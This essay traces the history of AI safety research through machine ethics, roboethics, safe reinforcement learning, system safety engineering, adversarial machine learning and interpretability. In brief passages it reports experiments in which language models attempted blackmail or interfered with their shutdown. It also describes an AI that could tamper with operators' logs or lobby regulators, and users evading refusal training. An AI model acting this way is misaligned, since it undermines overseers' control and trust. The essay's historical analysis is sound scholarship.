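Muehlhauser could include machine ethics in one text and exclude it from another because he used the term in two senses. In the chapter, he meant the question of what values a machine should have, which his institute was working on. In the history, he meant a body of writing by particular people, most of whom had not discussed superintelligence. He also suggested in the history that the chapter might be an exception to the communication gap.

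An established academic label may also have been useful, since the institute was trying to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 and Moor co-edited the book that contained the chapter. But Muehlhauser and Helm probably used the label sincerely, because they discussed the machine ethics papers in detail and quoted Moor's advice that "More powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics".

Later writers have mostly included machine ethics in AI safety. Russell and colleagues listed it among their short-term research priorities in 2015, and the 2023 survey *AI Alignment* made it part of alignment. Neither classification depends on machine ethicists having influenced later safety researchers. Both are easiest to defend if "machine ethics" refers to a question, as it did for Muehlhauser and Helm.

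### Roboethics

Roboethics needs separate treatment because it concerns how people should behave. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002, and *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) dates its first official use to a 2004 symposium in Sanremo, where philosophers, lawyers and social scientists met roboticists. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes among the roboticists. Some thought that ethics was not their responsibility, some cared about immediate questions such as helping elderly people, and others cared about long-term ones such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries. In AI safety, "long-term" usually meant something very different.

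A European research network then funded a roadmap with more than 50 contributors. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), Veruggio wrote that physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists had confronted the ethics of their work only after troubling events or public alarm. Roboticists hoped to start sooner. The roadmap covered about the next ten years and set aside robot consciousness and free will as premature. Military robots were among its most urgent concerns.

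Much of this work counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception, provided the robots use AI. Veruggio's 2010 article mentions limits on people's ability to explain, predict and control robots that learn, a concern that would fit easily into a recent safety paper. Yet Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser mention roboethics only in passing and do not discuss what it studied.

Neither of them explained why, but the ten-year horizon is a likely reason. The roadmap deliberately left out superintelligence, so someone looking for early warnings about it will not find them there. The roadmap also consisted of questions and a classification of issues, so it gave technical researchers no algorithm to improve on and little reason to cite it.

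The term "robot ethics" causes confusion too. Moor used it for what the Andersons called machine ethics. Veruggio (2012) warned in *Roboethics* that it had several meanings, including moral reasoning by self-conscious robots. A historian who takes the term in that sense will put roboethics under machine ethics, although its subject is closer to today's AI ethics and AI governance.

### How machine ethicists describe their own field

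The Andersons instead presented machine ethics as a new field of AI that drew on Bentham, Kant and the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross. They contrasted it with computer ethics, which had mainly studied how people use computers. Other researchers have since described machine ethics as the smaller of two branches of AI ethics, with the ethical use of AI as the larger. Neither description presents machine ethics as an early form of AI safety.

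Machine ethicists also wanted to improve ethics itself, an aim that histories of AI safety tend to leave out. The Andersons thought programming a moral theory would expose its inconsistencies, and they believed that nobody had explicitly stated the rule MedEthEx found. Moor expected that turning abstract ideas into programs would refine those ideas. These hopes have little to do with preventing harm from AI, so the Safety Conception accounts for only part of what machine ethicists were trying to do.

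Histories of machine ethics now also include work that most people would call AI safety research. One online encyclopedia's history continues into 2025 with experiments in which language models attempted blackmail or interfered with their own shutdown. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the value of Moor's categories for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act and planned liability rules.

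## Safe reinforcement learning and safety engineering

While machine ethicists wanted machines to work out the right thing to do, other computer scientists in the 1990s had the more modest aim of guaranteeing that a machine would not do certain things. Their work is closer to what Yampolskiy asked for in 2011, and it passes the test of stated intention more easily than most older research. Citations provide mixed evidence on whether AI safety descends from it.

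### A planner that leaves files alone

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of machines that do harm by following orders. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and added two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition the agent must never make false, even under direct orders. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make a condition false temporarily if it makes the condition true again by the end, but a direct order takes priority over this constraint.

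Suppose the constraint is that every file must either stay on the disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to its plan, the planner compares the action's effects with the constraints. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

1. **Disavow** the problem, if the effect was already true at the start (the file was already gone).
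2. **Confront** it, if the harm happens only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
3. **Evade** it, by arranging things so that the effect no longer breaks the constraint.
4. **Refuse** the action and look for another plan.

The file exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two options fail. The planner must copy the file to tape first or leave it alone.

These constraints forbid only new damage. If a private file is already open to everyone, the agent does not have to fix it. Weld and Etzioni also considered agents that would stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find such agents extremely annoying.

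The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world while it acts, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni said that the most important open question was how to relax the first two assumptions.

### Agents that check themselves after learning

Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at a US Navy laboratory, extended the idea to agents that learn. Learning helps agents handle situations their designers did not foresee, but it also makes them harder to predict. *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998) introduced the idea that some learning steps provably preserve a safety property. Gordon presented the fuller version, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms".

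Gordon's running example is a Mars lander that receives samples and data from rovers. One constraint might be that a rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. The system works as follows:

1. Each machine's plan is a finite set of states, such as "receiving" and "transmitting", with rules for moving between them.
2. Before launch, a program called a model checker searches every state that the plans can reach for a violation of the constraint.
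3. On Mars, the machines change their plans when something unexpected happens, such as the failure of a rover's radio.
4. The checker runs again. If it finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, which guides the choice of a different change or a repair.

A full check can be too slow for a machine that has to react quickly, and most of Gordon's paper is about speeding up the last step. She proved that some kinds of change cannot break certain classes of constraint, so those changes need no new check. For other changes, her algorithms recheck only the affected parts of the plan. In one experiment this was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

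Gordon's concerns extended well beyond space probes. In 1991 AT&T connected its generators to New York's power grid to help with a shortage. This caused a local overload that cut off AT&T's own power, and the failure spread to national communications and air traffic control. People had made that decision, but Gordon expected software agents to make more such decisions in future.

### Safe reinforcement learning and the constrained problem

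A policy is a reinforcement learning program's rule for choosing actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts safe reinforcement learning methods into two families.

The first family changes what counts as a good policy. For instance, a learner might judge a policy by its worst outcome instead of its average. In an example the survey takes from a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger, one policy averages about 311 points but has a worst outcome of 44, while another averages about 310 and has a worst outcome of 310. A cautious learner would choose the second. But such learners can become extremely pessimistic, because they give full weight to disasters that may never happen.

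The second family changes how the program explores. A program that tries random actions to learn how to fly a helicopter will crash it repeatedly, so researchers may start the program with demonstrations by a pilot or let it ask a teacher for advice. García and Fernández point out that the program needs some outside knowledge in dangerous settings. Without it, the program has to visit a disastrous state before it can learn that the state is disastrous.

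The constrained problem belongs to the first family. In its simplest form, it is:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward, C is the total cost (such as the number of collisions), d is the limit, and E is the average over all possible outcomes under a given policy. The survey cites Eitan Altman's 1992 work on this kind of problem.

A hospital delivery robot might have two routes. The short route through a crowded corridor earns 10 points a trip and causes 0.05 collisions on average. The long route earns 7 points and causes 0.01 collisions. The hospital allows at most 0.02 collisions a trip.

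| Policy | Average reward | Average collisions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 10 | 0.05 | No |
| Always take the long route | 7 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Take the short route on a random quarter of trips | 7.75 | 0.02 | Yes |

The best policy without the limit is always to take the short route, but with the limit it is the random mixture, which uses up the whole allowance.

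The hospital could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. The robot would always take the short route if the penalty were below 75 points, and always take the long route if it were above 75. The constraint is easier to set because the hospital only has to decide how many collisions it will accept.

García and Fernández identify three weaknesses in constrained methods, and the example also shows two of them. Someone has to choose the limit, and a limit on an average does not prevent any particular collision. The third weakness is that many of these methods define risk by the size or variability of the reward, which often has little to do with danger.

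"Safe" also has a broad meaning in this literature. The survey opens with the safety of the agent itself, such as an expensive robot, and it includes methods for collecting taxes in New York and managing investments. García and Fernández say that some of the techniques they include were not designed for risky settings but turned out to suit them. They were therefore already using the test of later effect to decide what belonged in their subfield. Anyone who counts everything in the survey as AI safety must also count a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson on decision-makers' attitudes to risk, whatever its purpose.

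### Nancy Leveson and system safety

Safety engineers start with accidents instead. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a survey of software safety in 1986 and the book *Engineering a Safer World* in 2012. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of the book's lessons to AI.

The first lesson is that reliability and safety are different. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe if a specification is wrong or the components interact badly. Strengthening a water tank makes it less likely to burst, but if the tank then holds water at higher pressure, a burst will do more damage.

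Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Engineers can't control the weather or other drivers, but they can try to keep the system out of hazardous states by setting constraints and making sure that each one has a controller to enforce it, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a government regulator. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the model is wrong.

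One of Dobbe's examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. Investigators partly blamed both drivers, but they also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The car could therefore have met its specification and still crashed. For Dobbe, the case suggests a constraint on the whole system, such as allowing Autopilot only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

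Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, credits this approach with significantly reducing accident rates, particularly in aviation. The approach is broader than the constrained problem in reinforcement learning because it covers managers, regulators and the people a system affects. Dobbe also applies it to a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of benefits fraud, a case that many accounts of AI safety would leave to fairness research.

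### How this work reached AI safety

Weld and Etzioni knew about safety engineering. They cited Leveson's 1986 survey and asked how agent safety relates to software safety in general, but left the question open. Gordon then built on Weld and Etzioni, so a chain of citations connects Gordon to Leveson.

Gordon's work mostly influenced aerospace research. In MIRI's interview *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, Muehlhauser asked Gordon, by then Diana Spears, who had built on her work. She named three main groups, at a NASA research centre, the research institute SRI International and the University of Southern California. The NASA researchers took up her work after she gave a talk there around 2000, and some of them later worked on aircraft control. She did not mention anyone from MIRI's circle.

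These researchers also held their own meetings, including a 2002 workshop called "Safe Learning Agents". In 2009 the volume *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper. This community was using the word "safe" for learning machines well before Yampolskiy's 2011 talk.

Early alignment writers seem to have found this work late. Yudkowsky did not cite Weld and Etzioni in 2001, as Muehlhauser points out in his history. Around 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that some work on safety engineering for AI "has already begun" and cited three works, by Gordon, Gordon-Spears and Spears. These are names the same researcher used at different stages of her career, so a reader could easily mistake her for a small research community.

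Yampolskiy and Fox also used her work, citing one of the three papers in two ways. They listed it, along with Weld and Etzioni's, among responses to Asimov's laws. After rejecting limits on behaviour for very capable machines, they cited it again as an early example of what they recommended. The paper was probably useful to them mainly as evidence that engineers could work on the subject at all.

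Safe reinforcement learning has a stronger claim to count as AI safety. García and Fernández published *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* in 2012. Four years later, Amodei and colleagues made safe exploration one of their five AI safety problems, called it arguably the most studied of them, and referred readers to García and Fernández's survey. They openly adopted an existing problem, along with its name and its literature.

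By contrast, Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper for its warning and not for its method. The paper's pothole robot and file-deleting program are clear examples of what they called "negative side effects", and its dont-disturb constraint was an early attempt at a solution. But none of the approaches they discussed for that problem drew on the constraint, and they said there was less earlier work on that problem.

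### The claim of descent from safety engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that AI safety has "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". They support this by comparing their four clusters of papers with older fields. Safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, work on robust classifiers resembles reliability engineering, and research on adversarial attacks resembles computer security.

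Specialists also make the comparison with control theory, and it is a good one. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that safe control "has a long history" while the study of safe reinforcement learning algorithms is at an early stage. These comparisons show that the subjects are similar, but not that one came from the other. To show that, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would need to trace citations, teachers or careers, as one can for Gordon's work at NASA.

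Specialists in safety engineering tend to say that AI research has failed to connect with their field. Dobbe writes that the field's lessons "have yet to be absorbed" in AI, and criticises *Concrete Problems* by name for concentrating on technical components. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had to translate a standard hazard analysis method before applying it to AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, still describe the lessons of past accidents as "unlearned". If they are right, safety engineering is more a related field whose methods AI researchers are now importing than the origin of most AI safety research.

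### Known hazards and machines that do not resist

The case for continuity can rest on shared questions and mathematics, even where earlier work did not influence later work. Weld and Etzioni asked how to stop machines from harming people while obeying their orders, which is recognisably a question about alignment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a more recent proposal, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a program that proves that the AI meets the specification. Gordon's system had simple versions of the specification and the proving program.

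The case against continuity is that the older methods need someone to name the danger in advance. A dont-disturb constraint protects only what its author thought of, and the hospital's robot counts collisions because somebody decided that collisions matter. In a related argument from 2016, Amodei and colleagues accepted that programmers can hard-code a helicopter to avoid the ground, but doubted that anyone could list every way a program running a power grid might fail.

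*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post by an alignment researcher who had worked at an engineering firm, takes this objection much further. Engineers can test a bridge because they know exactly what it should do. Nobody could write such an exact specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

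One commenter replied that Leveson's methods require only a careful list of unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible, not a complete specification. The post had already argued that a clever machine would find loopholes in a list of prohibitions, and that if it could reliably follow the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. The reply works well for a driverless car, but the objection is stronger for a machine that plans better than the people who wrote the list.

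A second difference is that none of the older methods was designed for a machine that works against its own safeguards. Gordon's agents check their own plans, which helps only if they run the check honestly. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by someone who had modelled loss of control for the UK government's AI safety institute, borrows its title from Leveson's book and still finds her approach useful. But it notes that an AI can "act back" on the people and systems meant to control it. The AI could, for instance, tamper with the logs that its operators rely on or lobby regulators, which makes safety engineering partly a security problem.

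These differences are good reasons not to credit Weld, Etzioni or Gordon with anticipating the problem of a superintelligent adversary, but weaker reasons for leaving their work out of AI safety. Standard research on safe exploration also assumes a machine that does not resist, so a rule against work with that assumption, applied consistently, would exclude one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The rule makes more sense as a boundary for AI existential safety.

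### Why include or exclude it

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh hope to attract participants and funding. They also worry that a narrow picture of AI safety misleads the public and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. Tracing AI safety back to engineering helps with all of these concerns. This does not make their history wrong, but it gives them a reason to treat AI safety's resemblance to earlier engineering work as evidence that it grew out of that work.

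Safety engineers also have an interest, since their expertise becomes more valuable if AI developers need it. Claiming that AI safety came from their field and complaining that it had ignored them would serve that interest equally well. Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues made the complaint, which fits the citations better.

When Muehlhauser interviewed Spears for MIRI, he referred to formal verification and several kinds of control system as "current AI safety methods", a name that few of their inventors would have used. He wanted to know whether such methods could keep up with more autonomous machines, and Spears thought autonomy was already ahead of them. MIRI may also have wanted allies, although neither of them says so in the interview. Spears had also served on the 2008–09 panel that Russell and colleagues later named as a forerunner of their research priorities, so she is linked to that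 effort even if no one involved had read her papers.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about existential risk had made a foolish mistake in their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields". The forum post on high-reliability engineering was partly a reply to him. It calls engineers' standards the bare minimum for advanced AI, admits that nobody knows how to meet them, and criticises OpenAI and its competitors for racing ahead anyway. This suggests that the post's author did not simply want to keep engineers out.

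## Adversarial robustness

Security researchers, like safety engineers, complained that AI researchers had ignored their field. They had spent about ten years studying how people fool machine learning systems before neural-network researchers made the subject famous, and two of them later wrote a history partly to say so. The two were arguing about who started adversarial machine learning, not about AI safety, whose researchers became interested in the subject later.

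An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. For instance, a model recognises a panda in a photograph but gives a different answer for an altered copy that looks identical.

### Spam filters, malware and ostriches

The early security work was about spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the data would not change in response to them, but spammers changed their messages each time the designers of filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between a designer who wants to limit the filter's mistakes and a spammer who wants to get past it without altering an email so much that it no longer sells anything. They built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best move, and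 in their tests it could do much better than an ordinary one. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon objected that real attackers do not know everything about the filter, and studied how much attackers would need to find out.

Security researchers therefore knew that simple linear models, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, were easy to evade. Some hoped that more complex models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They guessed that the model's complexity protected it. Both then joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), whose *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* showed that the guess was wrong. An attack designed for nonlinear models easily evaded them, including neural networks. The paper was meant to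 help designers choose a detector that would withstand such attacks.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examines what neural networks had learned. Half of the paper is about whether single units in a network have individual meanings, and it could as easily go into a history of interpretability. The other half reports that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify an image. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich. When random noise made a set of handwritten digits barely readable to people, a network still got about half of them right, but much smaller changes chosen to fool it made it fail every time. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. The paper gives no security or safety purpose, and none of its 13 references is to security research.

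A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. When a model adds up thousands of inputs, many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large one. Early accounts had instead blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, the property that Šrndić and Laskov had expected to protect their detector. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on altered digits, which cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it remained very confident when it was wrong. They noted that simple linear models are vulnerable to adversarial examples too. Security researchers had been publishing on that weakness since 2004, but the paper's related work section starts with Szegedy and colleagues and cites none of that earlier research.

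### *Wild Patterns* and the start date

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, wrote that the "primary misconception" about adversarial machine learning concerned its start date, "which is not 2014". They listed eleven recent papers that implicitly accepted that date, and instead traced the field to work on spam in 2004. They cited a well-known 2006 classification of attacks, a 2007 workshop, and an annual workshop on AI and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017 as evidence that a field already existed. Their timeline paired findings about deep networks with earlier findings about other models to show how much deep-network researchers had rediscovered.

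This is boundary-work on behalf of the people left out, and Biggio and Roli had a clear interest in claiming priority. Both worked on the 2013 malware paper, which *Wild Patterns* credits with several firsts. Their timeline also favors that paper because it dates work by publication at peer-reviewed venues, so the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which went online in December 2013, counts as 2014. Dating by preprints would reverse the order, because Biggio and colleagues did not post theirs until August 2017. The malware paper did come out first, but only by about three months.

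However, if Biggio and Roli had been serving only their own interests, they probably would not have started their history in 2004, since that date credits other people with founding the field. They also describe the two discoveries of 2013 as parallel, explaining that the two "started from different premises", and don't accuse anyone of copying.

Whether 2004 is the right date depends on how the problem is defined. Dalvi and colleagues were clearly working on the problem of an opponent who changes inputs to get past a classifier. But if the problem is why an accurate model fails on an image that looks unchanged, the work on spam is at most an anticipation in Merton's sense. A reader can see that a spammer has reworded an email, and few people would find it strange that this fools a filter. Biggio and Roli's complaint about neglect is better supported than their date, because anyone can check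 it against the reference lists, and those of the two early neural-network papers support it.

Other writers have gone back further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats optical illusions as adversarial examples for people, and concludes that the concept "long predates work in machine learning". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) mentions a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on the related problem of corrupted training data.

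Later papers have only partly adopted the correction. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) repeats the 2004 date and agrees that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware" of the older research. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* calls the work of Szegedy and colleagues "seminal" and then cites Biggio and Roli for the earlier date. But *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon, which is defensible only if the phenomenon is the invisible change rather than evasion in general.

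### How the subject entered AI safety

In 2015 Russell and colleagues listed security against manipulation among their research priorities. A year later, *Concrete Problems* made robustness to unfamiliar conditions one of its five topics but listed security only as a related problem. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both that paper and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which added deliberate attacks to robustness, alongside rare events such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Robustness was one of the later paper's four problems, with monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which concerns the setting in which people use a system.

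The first reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for including attacks was ordinary security, since a malware detector is of little use if malware can evade it. They cited the 2013 malware paper to show that attackers can exploit such weaknesses, so there is a citation linking the older security research to AI safety.

Funding arrived at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave its fullest explanation when it granted $100,000 to Stanford University for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. It expected excellent work of this kind "to be very important for AI safety", because such work tests how models behave at their worst. It also hoped that more funding would move the field in a direction it considered positive, and called the gift "a small nudge". This is an openly stated case of counting a neighbouring field as AI safety in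 order to influence it and gain allies.

Open Philanthropy made larger grants for the same reason, including $1.43 million to support Aleksander Madry's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used nearly the same words for grants to support Dawn Song and David Wagner at Berkeley, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, Robin Jia at the University of Southern California, Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford and Cihang Xie at Santa Cruz. The eight grants total about $4.1 million, and Open Philanthropy classed them all under potential risks from advanced AI. The dated ones are from 2021.

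The funder, rather than the researchers, may have written the phrase about improving AI safety. Staff at several of the universities reviewed the pages before publication and presumably did not object to the phrase, but that is weak evidence of what the researchers were trying to do.

The agenda and the grants are also not independent judgements. Open Philanthropy supported Hendrycks with a fellowship and gave Berkeley $1.11 million for work led by Steinhardt on robustness, value learning and other topics. However, Steinhardt's interest in robustness predates the agenda and goes back at least to *Concrete Problems*.

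A 2021 draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* names measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI as its four research directions, and leaves out adversarial robustness. The draft is unfinished, so the list may have changed, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy saw robustness as part of AI safety but not as central to alignment.

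### Whether small changes to images mattered

Some machine learning researchers questioned how relevant the study of invisible changes to inputs was to real attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked for realistic models of what attackers do, ideally drawn from attacks on real systems. An attacker rarely needs the altered input to look the same as the original. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of malware, which has to evade the detector but does not have to resemble a particular harmless program. They advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on small changes, as much of the field was doing.

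People worried about misaligned systems further object that making image classifiers harder to fool seems to do little about the danger they have in mind. They fear a system that understands its situation well and pursues the wrong goal, with no attacker involved. A network that mistakes a panda for something else has no goal that conflicts with anyone's.

One reply is that basic research often becomes useful in ways nobody planned. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, added a footnote saying that work on small changes could reveal how deep networks function and might matter for security later. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any research on neural networks.

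A better reply concerns reward models, which learn to predict what people would approve of and then help train other systems. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a system trained to get a high score from a reward model has an incentive to find and exploit the model's errors, much as an attacker would. This computer security problem can therefore arise without a human attacker, as a form of reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems* had already counted as AI safety.

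The other connection came through language models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and some users find inputs that get past the training. This is also a form of evasion, but the model may now carry out a harmful task competently instead of mislabelling a picture. Funding followed the shift to language models, with Open Philanthropy later paying $45,000 towards a project on adversarial training for them.

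These replies show that the problem carried over, but not that the solutions did. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, reports that adversarial training, the defence that Goodfellow and colleagues had made practical, generalises poorly in language models and makes them less capable. One of the alternatives it recommends trains a model against small disturbances to its internal activity instead of its input. This method keeps the idea of a small change but applies it in a way that the early papers on images did not.

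### Relevance gained later

If AI safety research means research that aimed to prevent harm from AI systems, the most famous early paper does not qualify, because Szegedy and colleagues wrote it out of curiosity about neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues fit the definition slightly better because they wanted to fix the flaw that paper described, but they also valued their training method for cutting a network's error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The security papers by Dalvi and colleagues and by Biggio and colleagues fit better still, because they aimed to keep systems working under attack. But the harm in their examples came from spammers and criminals, and the learning system was the protection. These papers qualify only if harm from AI includes what happens when people rely on a filter that fails.

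The test of later effect nearly reverses this order. The neural-network papers attracted the researchers whom Open Philanthropy then funded, many of whom apparently did not know about the work on spam. By this test, Szegedy and colleagues' paper became AI safety research some years after publication, around when people began applying its findings to reward models and language models. But the paper also led to better image classifiers, so the test, applied strictly, would classify it as capabilities research too.

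The early papers are better described as work that AI safety later drew on. This description credits their influence without attributing to Szegedy and colleagues a purpose they never stated. Robustness papers from after 2021 need to be judged individually, because some researchers wrote them with AI safety in mind, while others' only connection to it was a grant that mentioned it.

### Classifications in 2025 and 2026

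Recent classifications disagree on whether robustness counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review included "robust\*" among its search terms and separately made adversarial attacks one of its eight types of risk. Roytburg and Miller also counted robustness as safety, but Silva's 2026 count left out generic robustness. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) took a middle course. It adopted the same four-part scheme as Hendrycks and colleagues but moved alignment into its own hard problem, leaving robustness with security and performance.

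Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million, put "adversarial machine learning" first among its five groups of research topics. The topics in that group are about language models and include finding inputs that lead a model to break its developers' rules, testing whether people could control a model that was trying to sabotage them, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

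The accompanying guide for applicants narrows the subject further. Open Philanthropy wanted studies of models that competently pursue a forbidden goal rather than models that make mistakes, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved. It also said it was more interested in "safety", meaning violations that nobody is trying to cause, than in "security" against deliberate attackers. The first preference rules out the misread photographs of 2013 and 2014, and the second makes spam and malware a low priority. Open Philanthropy kept the older field's name for this group of topics, although neither of that field's founding problems would have been a strong candidate for a grant.

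## Explainable AI and interpretability

Szegedy and colleagues' question about the meaning of single units is part of the older question of how to understand what a model does. Researchers in explainable AI and in mechanistic interpretability have both worked on this older question, but many accounts of AI safety include only the mechanistic interpretability researchers.

### Explaining advice to doctors

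The first research on explanation concerned expert systems, which apply rules written by people. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria most likely to be causing an infection and recommended a treatment. It kept a trace of its reasoning and, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), used the trace to answer "why" and "how" questions. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had requested a piece of information, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and if asked how it had reached a conclusion, it listed the rules that had led there.

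Explanations were mainly meant to get doctors to use good advice. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that physicians would ignore an expert system that gave no rationale. But a list of the rules a program had used did not explain why the rules were true, or why the program tried them in that order. In 1988 William Swartout and Johanna Moore rejected the idea that such a list was enough, calling it the "recap as explanation" myth. NEOMYCIN, a later version of MYCIN for teaching, also stored the problem-solving strategies behind the rules, so it could explain those too.

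Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s, because experts know many things that they cannot easily put into rules. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation "XAI" to a 2004 paper, which was about computer-controlled soldiers in a military training game. The term became popular after DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on the subject. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and it wanted users to know when to trust them. It proposed three strategies:

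- changing deep learning so that networks learn features that are easier to explain;
- building models that people can interpret from the start;
- treating a finished model as a black box and fitting a simpler model to its behaviour.

### Feature attribution, step by step

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One of the best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

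Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying a loan, but gives one applicant only 30%. This applicant has a low income and has missed payments in the past. SHAP explains the 40-point gap as follows:

1. Work out what the model would predict from only some of the facts, by filling in the rest with other applicants' values and averaging the results.
2. Add the facts one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction.
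3. Repeat this for every possible order, because a fact's effect can depend on which facts came before it.
4. Average the changes for each fact.

| Facts supplied | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Low income only | 60% |
| Missed payments only | 50% |
| Both | 30% |

Low income lowers the prediction by 10 points if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so its score is the average, −15. Missed payments lower it by 20 points if they come first and by 30 if they come second, so their score is −25. The two scores add up to the whole 40-point gap.

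The applicant learns that the missed payments mattered more. But the scores do not show how the model combined the two facts. This model takes off 10 points for low income, 20 for missed payments and an extra 10 when both occur. A different model that took off 15 and 25 would receive the same scores. The difference may not matter to an applicant who only wants the main reason for a refusal, but it should matter to an engineer trying to predict how the model will treat other people.

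Saliency maps apply a similar idea to images by highlighting the pixels that most affected the output. By the late 2010s, some researchers distrusted them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

### The origin story of mechanistic interpretability

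Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. The researchers tried to work out from an image network's weights what its neurons computed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Some of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they compared their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

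Their best-known early result concerns "induction heads", a type of attention head. Attention heads are parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose the text so far is "ABABA". One head labels each letter with the letter before it. At the final A, a second head finds an earlier letter labelled "A", which is B, and raises the probability that B comes next. This explains part of the model's computation using components that anyone can locate and switch off.

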